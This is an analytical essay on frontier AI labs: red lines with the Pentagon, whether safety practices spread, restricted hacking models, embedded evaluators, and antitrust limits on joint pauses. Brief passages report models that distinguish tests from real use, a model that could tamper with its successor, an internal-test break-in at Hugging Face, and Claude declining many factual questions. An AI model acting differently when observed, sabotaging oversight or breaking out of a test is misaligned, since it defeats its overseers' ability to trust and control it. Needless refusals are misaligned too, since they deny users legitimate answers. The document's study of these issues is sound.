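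Whether a lab keeps its red line can depend on how severely the customer punishes refusal. Suppose keeping the line is worth 20 to the lab, counting money, reputation and conscience, and the contract is worth 5. Without punishment, the lab does better by refusing, whatever its rivals do. But if the customer can impose a loss of 40 on a lab that refuses alone, refusing alone is worth −20, so the lab signs.

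If every capable rival refuses too, the customer has much more to lose by excluding them all. Say the chance of punishment drops to 10 percent. Refusing together is worth 20 − 4 = 16 to each lab, which beats 5. This is the stag hunt again, so a lab should refuse only if it thinks there is at least a 69 percent chance that all its rivals will:

16p − 20(1 − p) ≥ 5, which means p ≥ 25/36

If two rivals decide independently, a lab should refuse only if each rival is at least about 83 percent likely to refuse too. If it gives each a 70 percent chance of refusing, it should sign, because both will refuse only 49 percent of the time.

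Anthropic refused after xAI had signed, so its choice does not fit these numbers. It must have valued the red line more or expected less punishment. If it thought a court had an even chance of cancelling the penalty, the expected loss would be 20, and refusing would be worthwhile for any lab that valued its red line above 25. Courts that can undo a punishment quickly therefore help labs keep such limits, and the September ruling makes refusal riskier for the next lab.

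### Why the labs did not refuse together

On 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which in effect described a stag hunt. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The Decoder counted about 225 early signatures, nearly 50 of them from OpenAI. By 10 March, Fortune put the total at almost 900. Separately, more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits.

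A joint refusal would first have needed enough labs to take part. xAI had signed three days before the letter appeared, so the Pentagon already had a frontier model, Grok, whose supplier had accepted its terms. If the other labs had refused, the Pentagon might still have settled for narrower terms from them, because it has since said that it wants to avoid depending on a single vendor. But it could also have relied on Grok or turned to open-weight models, which it can run without any supplier's involvement.

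The labs would also have needed to know more about one another than they could learn from the letter. Sam Altman had said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but he was already negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, according to an account in The Atlantic relayed by Hvylya. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that Google was in talks at the same time. Each company therefore had to guess what the others would accept in private. Competition law might have made it risky for them to agree openly to turn a customer away.

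Even if the labs had fully known each other's red lines, that would probably not have been enough, because OpenAI believes it kept its own. Its leaders could sign a contract for "all lawful purposes", add technical limits, and say truthfully that they still opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the example above, suppose a compromise contract preserves three quarters of the red line's value. Signing is then worth 5 + 15 = 20 to a lab, more than the 16 it gets by refusing alongside everyone else. A customer can therefore break up a joint refusal without frightening any lab, as long as its compromise preserves more than 55 percent of the red line's value. To prevent this, the labs would have had to agree beforehand on contract wording as well as principles.

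OpenAI later sought common terms. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and it asked the Pentagon to settle with Anthropic and to offer OpenAI's contract to every lab. Neither request succeeded. Google made a deal with weaker controls two months later, a day after more than 580 of its employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. By then Google could reason that refusing would deny the Pentagon very little. These employees had much less influence than the 2018 protesters, who opposed a contract that Google could give up without facing any threat.

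The industry united more easily against the government's punitive designation of Anthropic than behind the company's refusal. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company could oppose the designation without giving up any military work, and every government contractor had reason to fear the same treatment.

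## Do rivals ever copy a stricter lab?

No rival joined Anthropic's refusal, although it brought the company praise and new users. Dario Amodei believes that good practices usually spread, in what he calls a race to the top. He makes his fullest recent version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

### The recruiting argument

Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and Amodei says many of them joined because the company was known for a particular responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

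Amodei admits that this strategy involves a tradeoff. A lab that leads the field can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, though a lab in second place can still raise them somewhat. But leading also speeds up the whole field.

If the argument is right, rivals will copy some parts of a safety practice and leave out others. Suppose the practice costs a rival 10 a year to do properly, and going without it loses the rival recruits and customers worth 6. The rival won't adopt the full practice, but it will adopt a version that costs 3 and looks the same from outside, which leaves it 3 better off. Recruits can read a published policy but can't tell from outside how well a lab guards its model weights, so a rival has more reason to copy the policy than the security.

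Amodei's evidence from recruiting could also lead rivals to overestimate how much a given Anthropic practice matters to recruits. Rivals hear about the practice from people who chose Anthropic, and much less from people who didn't care about it and went elsewhere. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice because they think the company likes to hear it. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a rival that adopts the practice because it overestimated the benefit may drop it when hiring doesn't improve.

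### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have published one since. When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it listed this spread among the policy's successes and said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic 2026). OpenAI published its framework before the end of 2023. Google published eight months after Anthropic, in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The other nine companies published after the summit, where governments had secured a promise from companies to publish by a deadline.

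Imitation is therefore a better explanation for OpenAI's framework than for the later ones. But OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR instead, which was promoting such policies in 2023.

The followers also left things out of their frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records what each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. They include Anthropic's and those of less familiar companies such as Naver, a Korean internet company, and Magic, a start-up that makes coding models.

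| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

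All twelve companies describe safeguards, but a third never promised to stop development if the safeguards fell short. Cohere's framework mostly covers other problems, such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory decisions and insecure code.

New laws have since made it hard to tell whether labs are copying a stricter rival or complying with the law. California, New York and the EU have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks, and Anthropic thinks that its policy and others like it helped inform those rules. If so, this may be a strict lab's most lasting influence on its rivals, because a law also binds companies that don't care what recruits think. But California's law lets each company set its own thresholds, so it mainly requires the least demanding part of the practice, which is publishing a framework.

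Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the labs had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. Anthropic did hope that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but its test results were too ambiguous to be persuasive.

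### Filters against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4. These include classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* mentions that OpenAI rated the agent High. Anthropic says some companies have since built similar classifiers, though it doesn't name them.

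OpenAI would probably have added filters in 2025 even if Anthropic had done nothing, although the timing looks like imitation. Its models were reaching the same level of danger as Anthropic's. Before Opus 4 came out, OpenAI had warned that its deep research tool was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, and its framework already required safeguards for any model that crossed that line.

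Fear of lawsuits would have pushed both labs the same way, since each had already named the danger in its own policy.

Anthropic may still have influenced rivals by showing that the filters were affordable. The company says it adopted ASL-3 unilaterally and at reasonable cost. Most customers never ask a chatbot about dangerous pathogens, so a lab loses little business by refusing to answer. ASL-3 also covers security against theft of model weights, and OpenAI's framework calls for security controls on models it rates High. Outsiders can test a filter by typing in a forbidden question, but they can't easily check whether a rival has matched Anthropic's security.

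### Restricted access to hacking models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave access to only about 40 organisations. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security professionals. OpenAI had already started its vetting programme in February, the month it released the first model it treated as having High capability in hacking, so it wasn't simply copying Anthropic.

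OpenAI also rejected limiting access to a short list. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It planned instead to check identities and admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI became stricter as its models became more dangerous. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos had completed it in 3 of 10, and no model before Mythos had completed it. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up with Mythos.

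A week after that report, OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). This was much closer to Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI now had a model nearly as dangerous as Anthropic's, so it had the same reasons to limit access in addition to Anthropic's example.

The government was also asking for restrictions. The White House had reportedly urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". Fortune (2026) linked the limited launch to a 2 June executive order on vetting models before release. The launch is therefore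 almost no evidence that labs copy one another, though it is good evidence that they respond to the government.

By late summer, restricted access had become something labs could sell. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the Red tier, responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced hacking work, compared with 2 percent for the Blue version and 1.5 percent for the ordinary model. OpenAI also let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their own security products.

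Google came to a similar arrangement with different rules. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced that 3.5 Flash Cyber would go only to governments and trusted partners. The terms of its *Fairwind Program* include background checks on organisations and forbid them to share or sell access. According to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*, Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon mainly to security specialists and developers with demanding work while it continued to evaluate the safeguards. It released the model more widely about two weeks later.

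Within four months of Mythos, the three leading labs were all restricting their most capable hacking tools to customers they had vetted. Imitation probably played some part, since Anthropic had shown that a lab could announce a model, withhold it from most customers and still benefit from the attention. The government's requests and the similar dangers of the labs' models explain more of the change. The labs differed on how many customers to admit, and Anthropic has since opened newer versions of Mythos to any organisation that passes its checks.

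Not all the restrictions made money. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for hacking in September, it limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers. It warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted this disruption to ordinary customers under its own framework, after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Moonshot's missing data

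Moonshot differs from the typical lab under pressure from strict rivals because it publishes its model weights, so it can't check who uses them or filter every request. On 23 October 2026, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training.

Moonshot removed hacking material from both the text its new Kimi model learned from and the simulated tasks it practised on, but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The previous model scored 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

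Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. The commercial cost was probably small, since K3.1 Pro still had the highest general score of any open-weight model in late October. People who download the weights may be able to train some of the missing skills back in.

Moonshot had its own reasons to do this. British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on its earlier Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the same 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A week before the release, China had also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws.

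The draft rules can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before they came out, though it may have known what was coming. There is also no direct evidence that it was copying an American lab. It shared the American labs' aim of keeping hacking skills from attackers, but it used a method suited to a company that gives its models away.

Moonshot's stated aim is also limited to avoiding open-weight releases that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a marginal-risk standard. If OpenAI and Anthropic release stronger hacking models next year, Moonshot can release a stronger one too and still meet its aim. Even so, Moonshot gave up some measurable ability without signing the Accord, and several signatories of earlier pledges have not shown that they did as much.

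### Racing to the frontier as well as to the top

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic stays at the frontier to pull rivals toward better safety, but this also draws them into a faster race to superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a poor trade even if other labs reach that standard. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can have some influence without leading.

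Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a strict newcomer would have to raise safety effort across the industry to offset the risk it adds by joining the race. In the model, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 percent to 75 percent. To bring it back to about 54 percent, all three labs would have to devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 percent.

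That comparison is hard on Anthropic because it assumes that the other two labs would have stayed at 5 percent without it. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, or a less careful company might have taken third place. But the comparison does show that examples of copied filters can't settle the argument, because Anthropic's defenders also need to show that its presence hasn't sped up its rivals much.

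The Mythos episode provides little evidence on this question because GPT-5.5 appeared too soon afterwards for OpenAI to have started it in response. But it shows that a lead can be short, since Anthropic was alone at Mythos's level of hacking ability for only a few weeks. A lab that speeds up the field to gain influence may not keep its lead long enough to use that influence.

### What spreads and what doesn't

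Safety practices spread most easily when they impose little burden, when outsiders can see them, and when they help labs sell their products. A safety framework takes little effort to publish. Filters against biological weapons inconvenience few customers, and anyone can see that they work. A lab that checks who buys a hacking model can sell it to banks and security companies instead of keeping it off the market.

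Whether rivals copy a practice seems to depend more on how much they would have to give up than on how visible the practice is. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was highly public, but its rivals signed. The promise to halt development was public too, but a third of the frameworks never included it, and the leading American labs that made it have since weakened it. OpenAI gave up a lot by pausing in August, but the pause followed its own accident, not a rival's example.

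OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. This is a harder test of Amodei's argument, because these evaluators see a lab's secrets. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better protection also depends on the cost.

If the main obstacle is the burden of protections, a strict lab can probably do most for its rivals' safety by reducing that burden. When Anthropic made its filters block fewer legitimate requests, it also made it easier for other labs to use similar ones, provided it shares how it did so. But technical improvements can't do much to reduce the disadvantage of losing time by stopping a training run, and rivals who keep going gain from the delay.

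## Can competing labs check one another and lawfully agree on limits?

A lab that delays a model wants to know whether its rivals are delaying theirs. It can't easily find out, because they do most of their work in private. Agreeing with them on a delay may also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly holding back products.

### What a rival would need to see

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to slow training, monitor the models their staff use, and keep strong protections on the models they sell. The table shows what each lab would need to see to trust the other, and what it can see today.

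| Promise | What a rival would need to see | What it can see now |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down training | Computing power used, start dates, test scores for unfinished models | Announcements, and outside evaluators' reports with details removed |
| Monitor models used inside the lab | Which models staff use, what the monitoring covers, how the lab handles alarms | Risk reports and incident reports that the lab publishes |
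| Keep filters on public models | How often the filters fail, and what the lab does about dangerous users | The model's answers to anyone who tests it |
| Protect model weights | Access records and the results of attempted break-ins | Almost nothing |

Testing a rival's finished model leaves most of this table blank. Apollo Research gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the lab long before release, for example by tampering with the model that will replace it. Many risks depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. And some models can tell a test from real use. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and one of the two OpenAI models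 involved was never on sale.

A limit on speed is especially hard to check. Amodei has proposed limits on how fast AI may improve itself, modelled on the Cold War SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training a new model looks from outside exactly like one answering users' questions. The column also notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them.

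The speed of AI development is hard to measure even with access to a lab's internal information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, which had several plausible readings. A promise to improve models no faster than a set rate would need a better measure.

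### Labs testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its outer filters for the other, giving testers a little more access than customers had. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

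The exercise showed that two close rivals could publish criticism of each other's products without a quarrel. But Felstead points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the labs tested only models they had already released. Neither learned what the other was training or how its staff used unreleased models. The access also depended on goodwill. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

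In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to a permanent arrangement for warning one another about flaws in their models, threats, and worrying capabilities. Felstead notes that the public knows very little about how it works. A lab that reports a new jailbreak helps its rivals block it and loses almost nothing. It would lose much more by reporting that it had broken a promise, and the Forum does not inspect its members. The six did not include xAI or any Chinese lab.

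METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, came closer to an inspection. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The labs also showed METR non-public evidence about how well they controlled AI agents inside their companies. METR gave each lab a private report and published a general one. The labs could decide which of their secrets appeared in the published report but had no editorial control over it.

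### Evaluators inside the lab

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the lab can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. The two labs have since announced these appointments:

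| Lab | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's AI business | Models' behaviour and safeguards, including attempts to break them |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
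| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Not all of these evaluators are embedded in Amodei's sense. Anthropic gives METR its highest tier of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covered. SecureBio has the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations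 and need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and may tell the public about the limits on its work. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but it can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

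Altman promised "employee-like access", and several researchers think OpenAI has given less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

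Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord requires less than the pledge does. Because it requires only an external auditor or evaluator, Google, Meta and xAI could meet its December deadline without letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

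None of the published terms provide for evaluators to report to rival labs, so competitors learn only what the public learns, and at the same time. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run until about March 2027, and Anthropic may have released another model by then. In the theory of hidden capabilities, labs can coordinate their pace only if they notice cheating quickly, so a report every few months may be too slow.

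### Secrets that would prove the promise

The evidence that would best convince a rival is often evidence the rival could use to compete. In early October the labs and their evaluators were arguing over who would control what the evaluators published. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Both companies disputed parts of this account, and Anthropic's terms for METR ten days later were much looser.

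The fear remains, however. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, giving the same reason as for its earlier redactions. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which important evidence it had left out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speedup would hand others a roadmap.

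McCandlish's argument is reasonable, and it raises a serious problem for any pact between labs. If Anthropic promised to slow down, OpenAI could not examine the evidence that Anthropic had done so and would have to trust METR.

METR is in a good position to earn that trust because it now works at both labs. An evaluator could tell each lab whether the other had kept a promise without revealing how it knew. But precautions against leaks make this harder. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team inside Anthropic is sealed off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The Indian Express reports that the labs also discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR could still have separate teams run the same tests, if both labs let them measure the same things.

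Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they examine. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* puts the payment at $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says instead that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion of its own in building capacity for such work. The magazine also notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has had funding from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. These ties could easily give a rival a reason to distrust METR, though they do not show that it is biased,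 and its November report was inconvenient for Anthropic.

### What bank examiners can do

Amodei cites banking as a precedent. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside a large bank's staff because the bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, and supervisors on the inside can catch dangerous ones early. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

American bank examiners work for the Federal Reserve and other public agencies. A bank can't choose them, limit their visit to four months or withhold its most sensitive records, and their agencies can order it to change. Their findings are mostly confidential, though, so the bank's customers rarely see them. METR can publish what it finds but can't order Anthropic to change. A rival lab would want an examiner that can do both, because it needs to know about a broken promise and needs someone to stop it.

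Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people inside a frontier lab would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Krell as calling the arrangement a pilot.

Even powerful examiners can fail to get problems fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that supervisors had spotted serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Evaluators who have no power to order changes will depend even more on what a lab's managers, customers and regulators do with their reports. Amodei has since included embedded evaluators in the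 federal law he proposes.

### Why a joint delay looks like a cartel

If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, bread becomes more expensive. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such deals, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, share out customers or restrict output as illegal per se, which means a judge does not ask whether the agreement did harm or had a good purpose. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

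Two labs that agree to release their next models three months late are restricting output, even if they spend the time on safety tests. Customers have to use the older, worse models for those three months, and neither lab has to cut its prices to compete with a new model from the other. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat such an agreement as illegal per se.

An agreement to delay might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this because the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Labs that said competition was making AI dangerous would make nearly the same argument. They would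 do better to claim that the delay gives customers a safer product, or a market they are more willing to buy from.

Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Courts also won't enforce an illegal agreement. In the two-lab example with mild danger, a fine of a little over 10 would have stopped each lab from cheating on a careful rival, but nobody could collect that fine under an illegal contract.

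In a 2023 paper on coordinated pausing, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other labs should pause similar work until someone has investigated. They described four ways to arrange this, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed nothing |
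| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, though independent tests with fixed criteria help |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

The mutual auditor is the arrangement closest to METR's current position, but separate contracts offer only limited protection from antitrust liability. American courts have found a single conspiracy behind parallel deals with one company, as they did with Apple's similar e-book contracts with five publishers.

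Labs have more legal freedom if they respond to each other's moves without making an agreement, as in the repeated games. Felstead notes that American courts have refused to treat this kind of tacit coordination as a Section 1 violation. But it works only if labs can see what their rivals are doing, and privately exchanging release dates or product plans could attract an investigation. A report that an evaluator publishes is probably legally safer than one passed between two labs.

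European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements, and looser "concerted practices", that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks so that none had to fear a rival selling cars cleaner than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement.

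The treaty also allows an agreement that brings real progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient machines, because the cuts in electricity use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. The two cases suggest that labs should word a European agreement as a shared minimum standard that leaves each lab free to do better, which would resemble the washing-machine agreement. A shared ceiling on progress looks more like the agreement on AdBlue tanks, and its defenders would have to prove that the extra safety justified the restriction and that no milder limit would achieve it.

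### Safer cooperation, and what an exemption would need

Most safety cooperation does not restrict output, and Felstead thinks courts would probably allow it. Such cooperation includes testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and building shared safety tests. Labs should keep prices, customers and launch dates out of these exchanges. If two labs agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both could afford safety research, they would still be fixing prices. If one lab agreed to serve businesses and another to serve consumers, they would be dividing the market. American law protects competitors who lobby together, so labs can jointly ask the government to impose a limit that they could not lawfully agree on themselves.

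Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued for this kind of cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another, share the gains from success and the losses from failure, lose little if a rival cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. Joint research and outside oversight can improve some of these conditions without any agreement about output. A lab that has worked with a rival's safety team for two years, for example, will probably be better at judging that rival's promises.

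Labs still complain that the law is unclear, and in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Those guidelines presumed that a research partnership was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Among five frontier labs, a partnership of two might just have qualified, but a partnership of three would have left only two others. A slowdown needs as many labs as possible to take part, so the old guidelines would have been little help.

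The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives further protection to competitors that sign a contract for joint research. Courts must judge their work under the rule of reason, and the partners can limit damages to actual losses by notifying the government. The Act would probably cover shared tests for dangerous abilities, but it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a partner's products, and therefore most joint pauses.

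Felstead suggests amending it to allow a pause when labs respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyber threats. As drafted in May 2025, it would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance" about frontier model risks and let the government stop conduct that went too far. That would help labs warn one another, but it is less clear that agreeing to delay a product counts as assistance.

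Regulators could act faster than Congress by publishing new guidelines or by reviewing a specific plan in advance, which the Justice Department does on request. Customers and smaller competitors, who bring most American antitrust cases, could still sue, and a new administration could reverse the guidelines or the Justice Department's position. Congress has sometimes given stronger protection in emergencies. Under the Defense Production Act, the federal emergency agency FEMA set up a voluntary agreement in 2020 that let competing medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic and gave them a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General first had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

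Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination on speed are "legally challenging" and need government support, and The New Indian Express describes the proposal as an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative objects that it would create an AI cartel that protects Anthropic from newcomers. That is a real danger, because firms that agreed to slow down could also save money on research and keep their prices up. A short exemption covering only safety delays, with evaluators checking how the labs use the time, would answer much of the objection, but an open-ended waiver that let the labs set the limits themselves would not.

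### Laws that bind every lab

A legal duty that applied equally to all the labs would remove the need for an agreement. California, New York and the EU have each imposed duties that partly do this.

| Law | Main duties | Who falls outside | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Developers with revenue of $500 million a year or less have no duty to publish a framework | $1 million per violation |
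| New York's RAISE Act, which as signed applies from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Developers that do not put a model on the EU market | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

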